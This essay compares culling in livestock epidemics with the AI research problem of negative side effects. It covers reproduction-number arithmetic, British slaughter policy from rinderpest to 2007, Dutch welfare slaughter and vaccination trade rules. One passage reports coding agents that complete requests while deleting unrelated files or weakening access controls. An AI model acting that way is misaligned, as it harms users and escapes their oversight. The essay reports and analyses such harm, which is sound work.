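# Culling in livestock epidemics and limits on the side effects of AI systems

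## How culling stops an epidemic, and what counts as a side effect

Culling means killing livestock to stop a disease from spreading. Governments use it against swine fever, bird flu and foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, sheep, goats and pigs. When a strain of foot-and-mouth new to Mongolia turned up there in May 2026, the authorities killed at least 1,230 animals in two western provinces, according to Xinhua's *Over 1,200 animals culled in western Mongolia due to foot-and-mouth disease* (2026).

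By the official account, those animals carried the virus. Other campaigns have killed far more healthy animals than sick ones, and so have done a great deal of collateral harm, meaning harm to anything other than the infected animals they set out to remove. Any agent told to eradicate something, whether a veterinary service or a computer program, raises the question of what should limit the harm it does along the way. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) mentions a program that should eliminate a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. Epidemiologists and AI researchers have worked on their versions of the problem separately. Comparing the two is an analogy, not a finding of either field, and it may fail at some points.

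### How one farm infects another

Foot-and-mouth disease often spreads by direct contact between animals. People, vehicles, wildlife, milk and meat also carry the virus, and the wind can carry droplets from the breath of sick animals, as *Understanding foot-and-mouth disease virus transmission biology* describes. To predict whether an outbreak will grow, modellers usually count farms instead of animals. In *Disease Prevention versus Data Privacy*, which adapts a model from the British epidemic of 2001, each farm moves from susceptible to exposed, infectious, reported and finally culled. The modellers assume that a newly infected farm incubates the disease for five days, infects others for four days before anyone reports it, and stays infectious for one more day until a team culls its animals.

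The number of other farms it infects in that time is the between-farm reproduction number, R. In the simplest models, which Gunasekera, VanderWaal and colleagues (2025), in *Foot-and-mouth disease reproduction number*, set out in their review of field estimates, R is a product:

R = infections caused per day × days infectious

Suppose an infected farm infects 0.4 others a day. If the authorities empty it after five infectious days, it causes 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 infections. If they empty it after two, it causes 0.8. At 2.0 infections per farm, ten farms lead to 20 new infections in the first round, 40 in the second and 320 in the fifth. At 0.8, they lead to eight, then about six, and about three in the fifth round. An epidemic keeps going if the number of farms each infected farm infects, called R, is above 1, and declines if it is below 1, so Garske, Clarke and Ghani (2007), in *The Transmissibility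 of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in Commercial Poultry*, use R to judge whether control measures are enough.

Culling works mainly by reducing the number of days an infected farm can spread the virus. The virus needs living animals to multiply in, and *Multilevel model for airborne transmission of foot-and-mouth disease applied to Swedish livestock* treats the removal of a whole herd as the immediate end of that farm's transmission. The success of such measures "depends critically" on the time between infection and removal, according to *Predicting the Ability of Preclinical Diagnosis To Improve Control*. Movement bans and disinfection instead reduce the number of infections per day.

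Fast culling is not always enough, though. The invented farm causes 0.4 infections a day, so R falls below 1 only if the farm is emptied within two and a half days of becoming infectious. Under the timetable above, it has already been infectious for four days when someone reports the disease, so R would be 1.6 even if a team culled the animals immediately. The authorities would then have to reduce the daily rate by other means or kill animals on farms where nobody has yet seen a sick one. Killing animals that are not known to be infected, because they may be or may become so, is called pre-emptive culling.

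The amount of spread before the first signs therefore matters, and researchers disagree about it. Stenfeldt, Humphreys and Arzt (2026), in *Incubation phase transmission of foot-and-mouth disease virus in cattle*, infected two heifers and kept them for a day in each of four rooms, each housing four healthy heifers. The group exposed on the second day after infection stayed healthy. All four in the next group caught the virus, although the two infected heifers showed no signs until a full day after leaving them. Adding this early spread to a simulation of farms raised the number of affected farms by 33.7%. In an earlier experiment by Charleston and colleagues, however, cattle became infectious about half a day after their first lesions. Stenfeldt and colleagues attribute the difference to design, because the earlier team paired single animals for eight hours and theirs housed groups together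 for a day. That seems reasonable, but two infected heifers are limited evidence. If Charleston's team was closer to the truth, prompt killing on reported farms prevents more of the spread, and the argument for culling beyond those farms is weaker.

Field estimates of R vary a lot. Gunasekera and colleagues found ten studies from eight countries. The estimates had a median of 1.68 and ranged from 0 to about 13, excluding an extreme result from Uruguay. At the median, the product of rate and days would have to fall by roughly 40% to bring R below 1. That may not be enough in a particular outbreak, because the median combines places with and without existing immunity, and outbreaks at different stages of control.

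A fuller formula shows why crowded districts are so hard to control. *The optimisation of Salmonella surveillance programmes for pullet and layer farms* computes R for a single farm *j* by adding up the chance that it infects each of the others:

R<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − e<sup>−h(r<sub>ij</sub>)T<sub>j</sub></sup>)

T<sub>j</sub> is the number of days farm *j* stays infectious, and h(r<sub>ij</sub>) is the daily rate at which it would infect farm *i* at distance r<sub>ij</sub>. When the rates are small, the formula gives nearly the same result as the simple product. The sum has one term for every susceptible farm, so a farm with many close neighbours has a high R even if it is infectious only briefly. Culling an infected farm lowers R by shortening T, while culling a healthy farm lowers R by removing that farm's term from the sum.

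The Dutch bird flu epidemic of 2003 seems to have ended in the second way. The government banned movements, killed infected flocks and then killed flocks around them, first within one kilometre and later within three. Garske and colleagues calculate that in the Gelderse Vallei, the country's densest poultry district, the initial measures never brought R reliably below 1, and that the epidemic died out when susceptible flocks had run out. The virus infected 255 commercial flocks, and the campaign killed 30 million birds in 1,255 commercial flocks and more than 17,000 hobby flocks. Even in hindsight, the virus's transmissibility is hard to estimate. Garske and colleagues estimate that R in that district was 1.1 before the controls, while an earlier analysis put it at 6.5. They suggest that the estimates differ partly because the earlier team assumed that an infected farm takes much longer to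 pass the virus on.

### Which animals a cull takes

Stamping out means ending an outbreak by killing all susceptible animals on infected farms, with disinfection and movement bans. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), which sets standards for trade in animals, defines it slightly differently in its *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* (2022). Its definition covers animals that are affected or suspected of being affected and, "where appropriate", animals in other herds that have been exposed through contact with other animals or indirectly. The definition can therefore include animals that turn out to be healthy.

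A farm counts as exposed when there is evidence about that particular farm, such as a shared lorry or a purchase from an infected market. British officials in 2001 called such farms dangerous contacts. They also had a category for farms bordering an infected one. *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009) quotes the official definition of these as farms where animals "may have been exposed". The evidence for this is mostly the farm's location. Officials sometimes put the same sort of farm in different categories, so the records do not separate the two cleanly.

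In the swine fever epidemic of 1997–98, Dutch officials similarly extended culling to neighbouring herds after their first measures fell short. They had begun with the European Union's basic strategy of killing the animals on infected farms, stopping movements and watching the rest closely. But the virus kept spreading between herds that were typically less than a few kilometres apart, as *Local spread of classical swine fever upon virus introduction into The Netherlands* describes. Officials then also slaughtered herds within one kilometre of an infected one, which appeared to work. The public objected, chiefly because so many of the pigs were healthy.

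Most of the pigs that died were not in infected or neighbouring herds at all. They died because of the movement ban. Sows go on farrowing behind a ban and piglets go on growing, and on a farm that can send nothing to slaughter the pens fill up until the crowding is itself a cruelty. The term for killing healthy animals in this position is welfare slaughter. *A Concept for a Decision Support System Based on Practical Experiences* gives the Dutch figures:

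| Reason for killing | Pigs |
|---|---|
| In one of the 429 infected herds | more than 700,000 |
| Preventive killing in about 1,290 other herds | more than 1.1 million |
| Welfare, on overstocked farms | more than 9.2 million |

On these counts, welfare slaughter made up about 84% of the total and infected herds about 6%. *Modeling Classical Swine Fever Outbreak-Related Outcomes* puts the welfare share at 64% for the Netherlands, 87% for Spain and 60% for Germany. The two Dutch figures may differ because the sources counted different things. On either figure, most of the pigs killed were healthy and had never been infected. Removing them also worked against the transport ban, because the buy-out of overstocked farms put about 50,000 loads of live pigs on the road.

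### Objectives and what they leave out

In AI research, an agent is a system that picks actions to maximise an objective. Krakovna and colleagues use the standard description, in which the agent at each step receives the current state of its surroundings, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. It looks for the way of acting that brings the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less.

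Anything that does not change the reward has no weight in that total. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes to cross a room. The direct path takes six steps and runs through a vase, and the path around the vase takes eight. The robot would score −6 on the direct path and −8 on the other, so it walks through the vase. It would walk through a hundred vases to save a single step, and its calculation would be correct, because the objective does not include the vases even if its designers cared about them.

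*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, helped make this a standard research problem, called negative side effects. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues explain in *Negative side effects* that designers cannot simply write down the missing items, because much of what a system should not do is common sense that nobody thinks to specify, and many side effects are unknown during training. Some side effects come from clumsiness, as when an agent knocks things over, but greater competence does not solve the problem, because a very capable agent may use up every available resource or disrupt whatever gets in its way.

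The same difficulty, first seen in toy rooms, now arises in working software. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that write and run code, uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. Because the task is done, the user may never look for the damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change the user did not authorise as collateral damage.

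A veterinary service's instructions can have the same gap, even though the service is not a reward maximiser. It works under law, its inspectors have some discretion, and farmers can argue with them. WOAH defines eradication as "the elimination of a pathogenic agent from a country or zone", which doesn't mention animals. Someone who took this definition as a complete objective could meet it by killing every susceptible animal in the country. No government reads it that way, but the reasons for killing fewer animals have to come from outside the definition.

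### Eggs, vases and neighbouring herds

Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that breaks a vase in its path with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but the owner would mind only the broken vase. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the same work, defines a side effect as a disruption that is "unnecessary for achieving its objective". The broken vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it by taking a little longer, whereas making an omelette requires breaking eggs. A ban on all irreversible changes would protect the vase but also forbid the omelette, so Krakovna and colleagues prefer to subtract a penalty for impact from the reward.

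These examples combine two distinctions. The first is whether the harm is a means, so that the damage itself helps bring about the goal, or incidental, contributing nothing to it. The second is whether the harm is necessary, which depends on whether the agent had another way to reach the goal. Breaking the eggs is both a means and necessary, while breaking the vase is neither, so in these simple cases it hardly matters which distinction one uses.

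The difference between the two distinctions matters a good deal in a cull. The deaths of the pigs on overstocked Dutch farms were incidental, because it was the ban that was stopping the virus. But once the ban was in force and the pens were full, it is not obvious that anyone could have saved the pigs. So their deaths look like the broken vase if the test is whether the harm was incidental, but may look like the broken eggs if the test is whether it was unavoidable.

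Healthy herds next to an infected farm are harder still to classify. According to Tildesley and colleagues, the British pre-emptive culls of 2001 were meant to find undetected infection, and "culling uninfected farms was not an explicit aim". By that account, a healthy neighbouring herd was killed by mistake, because nobody could tell it from an infected one. But they add that removing uninfected farms also helps to control an epidemic, because it leaves fewer farms for the virus to reach. In the formula above, the healthy neighbour's term drops out of the sum. The herd's death is therefore incidental to the cull's stated purpose but still helps to bring about the result. An authority that benefits from such mistakes has less reason to avoid them than its stated purpose would suggest.

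A rule against incidental harm would cover the trapped pigs but might not cover the neighbouring herd, whose death is useful for stopping the epidemic. A rule against unnecessary harm could cover both, but someone would have to judge what is necessary. During an outbreak, that judgement depends on quantities that researchers still dispute years later, such as R and the length of the hidden infectious period.

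How much of the killing counts as necessary also depends on how the goal is worded. Foot-and-mouth disease causes a short fever, and in 2001 some British animals caught it and recovered without anyone reporting the farm. If the goal is only that an animal should stop being infectious at some point, even killing an infected cow may be unnecessary. Governments usually want the virus gone soon, and they want to regain disease-free status, the official recognition on which much of the livestock trade depends. More of the killing counts as necessary when the deadline is tighter.

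## The case for killing quickly by a fixed rule

Nobody knows the reproduction number R precisely during an outbreak, so nobody can be certain which deaths are necessary. Defenders of culling by a fixed rule therefore argue for deciding beforehand when to kill. Under such a rule, culling begins once a vet confirms the disease on a farm, without officials first considering whether one herd might recover or another could be shut in a barn.

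The main argument is that delay lets the disease spread. If each infected farm infects 0.4 others a day, as in the invented example above, and 300 farms are waiting for a slaughter team, one day's wait adds 120 infected farms. Alex Donaldson ran the Pirbright Laboratory, Britain's centre for foot-and-mouth research, during the 2001 epidemic. *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (Donaldson, 2016) cites Britain in 1967–68 and Denmark in 1982 as good evidence that killing animals quickly on infected farms works. This support is somewhat persuasive because Donaldson vehemently opposed the killing of neighbouring herds in 2001.

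Owners' incentives are another reason for a rule. A farmer who reports the disease loses the herd, while one who keeps quiet may sell the animals or see them recover. The *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001 Inquiry Report*, from Iain Anderson's official inquiry, quotes earlier inquiries on the consequences. In 1923–24, rumours of the disease led people to rush animals out of one district before the ministry could ban their movement. In the epidemic of the early 1950s, a single outbreak that nobody reported in time led to half of all the others. According to Hansard (1924), the record of debates and answers in Parliament, an MP asked during the 1923–24 epidemic whether a farmer who believed he could cure his own cattle might try it at his own risk. Such an attempt would have put his neighbours at risk too.

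If slaughter is certain, owners have even more reason to hide the disease, so a fixed rule needs a way to get them to report it. Governments have used both threats and payment.

### From cattle plague to foot-and-mouth

The rule began with rinderpest, or cattle plague, a highly fatal viral disease. Pope Clement XI ordered Giovanni Maria Lancisi, chief physician of a Roman hospital, to study it, and Lancisi began a book about it in 1711, according to the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. AVMA's *Rinderpest eradicated* recounts that in 1714 Lancisi advised the authorities to stop cattle movements, kill infected animals and bury them deep. Before that, people had relied on prayer and quack cures. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Centuries-old plague joins ranks of the dead* describes a harsher version, in which a whole herd was killed if any animal in it was sick. The penalty for resisting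 was hanging, drawing and quartering for laymen and the galleys for priests.

The outbreak in the Papal States ended within nine months, while rinderpest killed more than 200 million cattle across western Europe between 1711 and 1769. It is unclear how much culling contributed to this difference, because Rome also halted the cattle trade and kept healthy herds apart.

British orders in 1747 required slaughter and burial within 24 hours. In 1865 the steamship *Tonning* brought cattle infected with rinderpest from the Baltic to Hull, and within weeks the disease was out of control. According to *The Murrain Now Known As Rinderpest*, nobody in the Privy Council thought to look up what had happened in the previous century. Owners wanted cures, and opinion turned towards stamping out only after the cures had failed. Stamping out then cleared the country within months. Woods (2011), in *A historical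 synopsis of farm animal disease and public policy*, notes that the policy also limited imports and allowed quarantine as an alternative to slaughter.

Foot-and-mouth disease was a less obvious target, because most animals survive it. British governments made no attempt to eradicate it in the early nineteenth century, and from 1877 they tried isolation alone. In 1883, the worst year, the disease affected 219,000 cattle, 217,000 sheep and 24,000 pigs. The government turned to slaughter in 1885, and the disease disappeared the next year. Woods describes much resistance during this period. State vets, supported by aristocratic cattle breeders, held that the national benefit outweighed the local and individual costs. The breeders also had a commercial interest, because they sold pedigree animals to countries free of the disease, such as the United States and Canada (Berdah, 2025, *Situated efficacy*).

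An episode in 1892 shows the policy working as its defenders intended. On 4 February inspectors found infected cattle from a Danish cargo at Islington market in London. Of the 68 animals in the cargo, 24 had already gone to buyers as far away as Colchester and Aldershot. By 7 February the authorities had traced and killed all 24. They also closed the London markets and stopped live imports from Denmark and the Netherlands. *Foot and Mouth Disease*, an editorial in the Veterinary Record that year, congratulated the authorities and put the cost of the disease, in the years when it was common, at no less than a million pounds a year.

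It is hard to say how much of this success came from killing. In 1922 the minister of agriculture, Sir Arthur Boscawen, told Parliament that the policy had kept the country practically free of the disease for 32 years at an average cost of £9,000 a year (Hansard 1922). According to Anderson's inquiry, officials rarely used their power to slaughter before the 1920s. "Rarely" may be too strong, since they killed more than 10,000 animals in 1912. But if few herds were killed in most years, import bans and movement controls probably account for much of the success, and the record is weaker evidence for slaughter than Boscawen supposed.

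### The rule under attack in the 1920s

The first severe test came in January 1922, when the disease spread among cattle that dealers were taking from market to market. The ministry heard of it on the 23rd and recorded 33 outbreaks in the first week, 294 in the third and 30 in the eighth. By then it had counted 1,029 outbreaks and killed 48,097 animals, including about a third of one per cent of the country's cattle. London County Council's medical officer put the number of outbreaks at 1,125 by October.

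The teams could not always keep up. One MP said that many cattle in Yorkshire had recovered, or nearly recovered, by the time anyone came to kill them. In reply, Boscawen admitted some delay and blamed the number of outbreaks (Hansard, 1922). A rule valued for its speed works badly in such cases, because the farmer still loses the animal but the neighbours have already been exposed.

The disease returned in August 1923 and caused a larger epidemic. By the following February there had been 2,600 outbreaks, and the ministry had killed about 161,000 animals. Cheshire alone lost 34% of its cows. Noel Buxton, who had just become minister, visited an infected farm in Middlesex where six cows were ill and the slaughterers killed 80 cows and 60 pigs. In Hansard's *Diseases of Animals Money*, Buxton defends the slaughter by describing what isolation would require. The farm already had policemen at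 the gate and disinfectant on the footpaths, but nothing could keep out a poacher after rabbits. Most farm buildings were unsuitable for isolation, and sheep from different flocks grazed together on open pasture. The ministry had tried isolation on a few farms, and some of them had still passed the infection on.

Several MPs were unconvinced. Edward Wood warned that if such bills kept coming, people would say they were paying for no result. Captain FitzRoy thought the whole question would have to be reopened if slaughter failed this time. He also criticized the usual comparison with France, which relied on isolation and was said to lose £5 million a year. The French figure covered farmers' losses, while the British one covered little beyond compensation and administration. Farmers in the restricted areas could not sell their animals, and FitzRoy said many whose herds never caught the disease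 lost more than those who received compensation.

FitzRoy was right about the accounting. Another member, Francis Acland, proposed averaging the cost over many years. Thirty years at £9,000 a year, plus about £750,000 for 1922 and an estimated £3.25 million for 1923–24, averages roughly £130,000 a year. But the omitted losses would have had to be enormous to raise that to the French figure, even allowing for the size of France.

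The government kept the policy, and the epidemic subsided. According to Hansard (1930), outbreaks fell from 1,929 in 1923 to 1,440 in 1924 and 260 in 1925. But Britain had only two years without the disease between 1922 and 1967. Slaughter could end an epidemic but could not stop the virus from arriving again in a shipment of meat.

The ministry also did not apply the rule equally. In 1922 it isolated the animals in 51 cases instead of killing them, and in early 1924 it did the same on 26 premises around Cheshire. It mostly spared valuable pedigree herds. Boscawen argued that their owners tended to have suitable buildings and that the country could not do without such animals. Acland complained that the ministry had begun isolating ordinary fat cattle to save money, and doubted that 51 exceptions in over a thousand cases were worth the risk. The infections that Buxton's staff traced to farms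 where animals were isolated support Acland. The exceptions also raise a question of fairness. Pedigree breeders' herds were the most likely to escape slaughter, yet Lord Strachie says in Hansard (1924) that all the great breeding societies were emphatically for it.

### The 1967 epidemic and the Northumberland Committee

Another serious outbreak led to mass slaughter in the winter of 1951–52, and small breeders, journalists and some vets asked why Britain was not using vaccines instead. German researchers had produced a workable vaccine in 1938, and continental countries were vaccinating against the disease. The ministry answered that protection lasted only six months, that vaccinated animals might carry the virus without showing signs of it, and that the vaccines did not work in pigs. A committee under Sir Ernest Gowers agreed that vaccines were not reliable enough for routine use in Britain,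 but thought they might become indispensable in a very severe epidemic.

Berdah adds that the ministry had reasons it did not give. Pirbright could not yet make enough vaccine, despite years of secret military funding, and imported vaccine would have cost scarce foreign currency. So the 1952 refusal did not rest only on a judgement that slaughter worked better.

The next large epidemic, in 1967–68, was the worst of the century up to then. Reynolds and Tansey (2003), in *Foot and Mouth Disease*, count 2,228 outbreaks over nine months and nearly 450,000 animals slaughtered. They report that the epidemic was attributed to pig swill containing infected Argentine lamb. A government-appointed committee under the Duke of Northumberland published its main findings in 1969.

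The Northumberland Committee recommended that Britain keep its slaughter policy, but rely on slaughter alone only if limits on meat imports greatly reduced the chance of new outbreaks. Without those limits, according to *Britain Retains F&M Slaughter Policy*, a summary by the American cattle vets' association (AABP), the government should add ring vaccination, which means vaccinating animals in a belt around an outbreak. The committee put the cost of ring vaccination at about $2.5 million. If past outbreaks were a guide, slaughter and ring vaccination together would cost about as much as slaughter alone. However, the summary also notes that existing vaccines were less effective in pigs than in cattle.

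The committee's practical advice was mostly about being ready:

- Speed in killing infected and in-contact animals, disposing of carcasses and disinfecting farms was vital, and needed disciplined workers under trained supervisors.
- The ministry should plan its staff and equipment before an outbreak, and should ask the army for help without delay.
- Burying carcasses was better than burning them.
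- Plans for ring vaccination should be in constant readiness.

On 1 May 1969 the minister, Cledwyn Hughes, accepted the central bargain, announcing that from October countries where the disease was endemic could send Britain only boneless beef and processed offal. Britain would go on relying on slaughter, with plans for ring vaccination in reserve. In the exchange recorded in Hansard (1969), one MP objected that the committee's main proposal had been a complete ban on beef from those countries, although Hughes had already told the House that the committee thought boneless beef would be nearly as safe if exporters kept to the standards. Another MP was alarmed that the report, on a quick reading, seemed to say the origin of the epidemic could not be identified. An unknown origin would matter because the case for slaughter alone now depended on keeping the virus out.

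### Recent outbreaks

Britain's best recent example came in 2007, and Anderson (2008) reconstructs it almost hour by hour in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*. A vet saw sick cattle in Surrey on the evening of 2 August. The laboratory confirmed foot-and-mouth the next afternoon, and the government stopped all livestock movements in the country that day. Slaughter teams killed the infected animals on 4 August. The virus had escaped from the Pirbright site, where government scientists and a vaccine company both worked with it.

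The outbreak infected eight farms in two clusters. Teams killed animals there and on other farms they judged to be dangerous contacts. Emergency vaccinators were ready within five days, but the minister decided against using them, first in August and again in the second phase. Britain got its disease-free status back the following February.

Anderson's verdict is favourable, but the small number of livestock in the area also helped by slowing the virus. Officials also made a serious mistake when the chief veterinary officer declared the disease over on 8 September. Four days later the laboratory confirmed another case. The virus had travelled 16 kilometres, apparently through an infected farm that nobody had found.

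In 2025 the disease returned to central Europe. Germany had one outbreak, in a small herd of water buffalo near Berlin in January, and ended it without vaccinating. That spring Hungary had five infected farms and Slovakia had six, some with more than a thousand cattle. Both countries vaccinated on a limited scale to slow the spread until teams could kill the vaccinated animals, a policy known as vaccinate-to-kill.

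These cases are good evidence that fast killing works when vets find the disease early and few farms have it. They provide little evidence about outbreaks in which the virus spreads faster than the teams can respond. In 2001 at least 57 farms were infected before anyone reported the disease, according to the National Audit Office (2005), and the authorities eventually killed at least six million animals.

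### When the disease or the farms change

A rule that officials apply without argument is also easy to keep after the reasons for it have changed. The reasons had already changed when officials moved from rinderpest to foot-and-mouth. Most of the animals killed for rinderpest would probably have died anyway, but most of those killed for foot-and-mouth would have lived, so the case for killing them had to rest on lost milk and meat and on trade.

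The rule did not fit some diseases at all. Around 1900 the state vets turned to bovine tuberculosis and to brucellosis, which makes cows abort. Cattle with tuberculosis showed no clear signs until late, and inspectors could not recognise a cow with brucellosis unless they caught it aborting. According to Woods, the vets hoped laboratory tests would make stamping out possible, but the tests showed that up to a quarter of the national herd was infected, and slaughter on that scale was too expensive. In this case officials did notice the poor fit, because they could not even begin to apply the rule.

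A change in farming is harder to notice, because the rule can still be applied and simply kills more animals. Dividing the animals killed by the number of outbreaks gives a rough measure:

| Epidemic | Outbreaks | Animals killed | Animals per outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922, to 20 March | 1,029 | 48,097 | 47 |
| 1923–24, to February | 2,600 | about 161,000 | 62 |
| 1967–68 | 2,228 | nearly 450,000 | about 200 |
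| 2001 | more than 2,000 | at least 6 million | about 3,000 |

The last figure is not strictly comparable, since it includes neighbouring herds and animals that died because of movement bans. The policy stayed much the same during the rise up to 1968. Larger herds are a likely reason for that rise, although the mix of species matters too.

Between 1967 and 2001 the average dairy herd in England and Wales grew from 30 cows to 76, and the average breeding flock from 131 ewes to 267. The number of livestock markets fell by half, and the number of abattoirs in Great Britain fell from 2,200 to 360. Farmers often kept animals on scattered pieces of land. The number of front-line state vets fell from about 270 to 220. The Northumberland Committee had asked for links with the army, but these lapsed. The advice on burial had also become harder to follow, because officials now worried about groundwater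 and the water table was very high in the wet spring of 2001.

*The foot and mouth crisis* argues that the slaughter policy assumed a more localised industry, in which outbreaks could be contained locally. History & Policy's *Abigail Woods* recounts that Woods, a historian, was studying earlier epidemics when foot and mouth broke out in 2001, and noticed how closely the government's policy resembled that of the late nineteenth century.

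The case for the rule depends partly on the capacity to carry it out. Anderson's inquiry found that the traditional methods worked in 2001 wherever cases were few and the teams had enough people. Defenders can fairly take this as evidence that the principle was sound and the capacity was lacking. But without enough capacity, an order to kill at once doesn't produce quick killing. Suppose vets confirm 70 infected farms a day, about the rate at the height of the Cheshire epidemic, and the teams can clear only 50. After five days, 100 farms are waiting, and if each causes 0.4 infections a day, together they infect 40 more farms daily.

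British governments reviewed the policy in 1922, 1924, 1954 and 1968, each time because a severe epidemic had forced them to. After 1968 there were no large epidemics, and no large inquiries, for more than thirty years. Anderson's inquiry found that there had been no recent public debate on slaughter and vaccination before 2001, and recommended that officials routinely review old lessons as circumstances change. Reviews held between outbreaks would not slow culling during one. A government can refuse to argue about individual herds during an epidemic and still schedule a check, in a quiet year, of whether its teams could cull the animals on farms as they are now.

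## The case for vaccinating and letting animals live

A country may have enough people to vaccinate its livestock even when its slaughter teams fall behind. In the winter of 2025–26, vets, students, soldiers and firefighters vaccinated 92.1% of some 700,000 cattle in south-western France against lumpy skin disease in less than six weeks, or more than 15,000 a day. *Les apports de la science pour lutter contre la dermatose nodulaire contagieuse* (Leseul and de La Provôté, 2026), a report for the French parliament's science office, gives these figures.

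The virus cannot multiply in an immune animal or a dead one. If a vaccine can keep healthy neighbouring herds from catching and spreading it, killing them is unnecessary in the same sense as breaking the vase, because the goal can be achieved without it. Vaccination is slower, and most of the dispute is about how much slower it is and what can go wrong in the meantime.

### What a vaccine does in an outbreak

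Vaccination lowers R by leaving fewer animals that can catch the disease. If vets vaccinate a share *c* of the animals, and the vaccine protects a share *e* of those, then in the simplest models R falls to

R × (1 − c × e)

The epidemic declines once c × e is larger than 1 − 1/R. For foot-and-mouth disease, at the median R of 1.68, that means protecting about 40% of farms. Lumpy skin disease, a viral infection of cattle spread mainly by biting flies, is more contagious and needs much higher coverage. Leseul and de La Provôté cite an estimate from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) that a visibly sick animal can infect 16 to 19 others, which would mean protecting about 94% of cattle. But they also report that more than half of infected animals never show signs. If those animals infect few others, the average is nearer 8 or 9 and the threshold is a little under 90%, which roughly fits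 their target of 80–90% coverage.

The formula leaves out how long immunity and symptoms take to develop. Emergency vaccines against foot-and-mouth disease begin to protect cattle within about a week, but the lumpy skin disease vaccine takes two weeks to a month. It also does nothing for an animal that is already incubating the disease, and incubation can take up to four weeks. A cow infected by a fly three weeks after the injection, before it is immune, might not show lumps for another four weeks. So a herd can produce new cases seven weeks after vaccination even if the vaccine works as it should.

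A vaccine can also hide an infection, because some vaccinated animals catch the virus, show few signs or none, and may pass it on before anyone notices. Foot-and-mouth virus can persist in the throats of cattle and sheep for more than 28 days, whether or not they were vaccinated. Vets call these animals carriers, and fear of them has been a common reason for killing vaccinated herds. However, African buffalo are the only carriers proven to transmit the virus, according to WOAH. The risk from a single carrier cow is probably very small, but the total risk is larger in a country that keeps hundreds of thousands of vaccinated cattle.

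Whether hidden infection is a serious obstacle depends on how well tests can detect it. Manufacturers make foot-and-mouth vaccine from killed virus and purify it to remove almost all the non-structural proteins, which the virus makes only while multiplying. Antibodies to these proteins are therefore a sign that an animal has been infected, even if it has also been vaccinated.

The test works better for herds than for single animals. Suppose it detects 70% of infected animals and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a herd with three infected cattle, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. With one infected animal, the chance is 70%, and a herd of 200 with no infection would produce two false alarms on average. Vets therefore have to follow up positive results, and they can still miss a herd with a single silent case.

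Lumpy skin disease has no antibody test that can tell vaccinated animals from infected ones, and the available test detects only half of vaccinated animals. This is one reason the argument for letting animals live is stronger for foot-and-mouth disease.

### How long trade has to wait

Exporters lose money for as long as their country is without disease-free status, and the waiting period depends on what happens to the vaccinated animals. Park (2025), in *WOAH procedures for recovery of FMD free status without vaccination*, sets out the current minimums for a country that was free of foot-and-mouth disease without vaccinating:

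| Policy | The wait starts at | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|
| Slaughter alone | disposal of the last animal killed | 3 months |
| Vaccinate-to-kill | disposal of the last animal killed or slaughter of the last vaccinated animal, whichever is later | 3 months |
| Vaccinate-to-live | disposal of the last animal killed or the last vaccination, whichever is later | 6 months, or 3 with enough evidence that infection is absent |

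All three policies include stamping out on infected farms. Vaccinate-to-live also requires a survey for antibodies to the non-structural proteins, to show that the virus is not spreading among the vaccinated animals.

The difference between the last two policies can be smaller than it looks. Suppose a country finishes both its slaughter on infected farms and its vaccination on 1 March. If it then takes a month to kill the vaccinated animals, it can recover its status on 1 July at the earliest. If it keeps them, it has to wait until 1 September, or until 1 June if its evidence is good enough for the shorter period. Keeping the animals could therefore be faster in theory, but a government cannot count on this during an outbreak because it doesn't yet know what its surveys will find.

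The time a country takes to regain disease-free status depends on more than the minimum waiting period. In 2025 Germany regained its status 95 days after losing it, without vaccinating. Hungary, which used vaccinate-to-kill, took 191 days, or 146 from its last case. Slovakia, with the same policy, regained its status on 31 October, according to DAERA (2026), Northern Ireland's agriculture department. Germany had only one outbreak, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much time vaccination itself added.

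A country can also reduce the loss by drawing a containment zone around the outbreaks. WOAH can then restore the status of the rest of the country while work continues inside the zone, as it did for most of Germany after 62 days. This helps the case for vaccinate-to-live, because a long wait matters less if it applies to one district. A country can instead keep vaccinating and apply for a different status, free where vaccination is practised. *Recovery of official FMD-free status* (Popovic, 2025) gives the wait for that status as six months from disposal of the last animal killed. But some importers accept only animals from countries that do not vaccinate.

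The waiting periods are partly convention, and they have changed. The six-month route for countries that keep their vaccinated animals entered WOAH's code only in 2002. Importers have a fair reason for caution, since they suffer the consequences if an exporter declares itself free too soon. But as tests improve, a longer wait merely because the animals are alive becomes harder to defend.

### From a ban to a list of options

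Until the early 1990s, several European countries vaccinated their cattle against foot-and-mouth disease every year, while others, including Britain, relied on slaughter. The European Community wanted all members to have the same policy so that animals could move freely in its single market. A 1990 directive ended routine vaccination by 1992, because the disease had become rare, annual vaccination was expensive, and some outbreaks had come from badly inactivated vaccine or from the laboratories that made it. Countries could still vaccinate in an emergency with the Commission's approval.

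The ban was reasonable as long as the virus stayed out, but within a few years it left nearly every cow on the continent susceptible. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban during the epidemics of 2001. After the epidemics, the Union replaced its old rules with a 2003 directive that kept the prohibition on routine vaccination but made emergency vaccination an ordinary option instead of a last resort. Slaughter without vaccination still had a trade advantage. *Control of outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease*, a chapter of that directive, allowed a country that had not vaccinated to recover its status three months after its last outbreak.

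The current Animal Health Law has applied since 2021. When one of the most serious listed diseases breaks out, Article 61 requires authorities to take one or more measures from a list that includes killing and vaccination. More detailed rules still require them to kill the susceptible animals on an infected farm, with some exceptions. Governments therefore have much more choice about healthy animals on other farms than about the animals on an infected one.

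Countries free of foot-and-mouth disease still do not routinely vaccinate against it, so vaccination can only start after the virus has arrived. Any comparison between vaccination and culling in Europe therefore involves vaccination that starts late.

### The Netherlands and Uruguay in 2001

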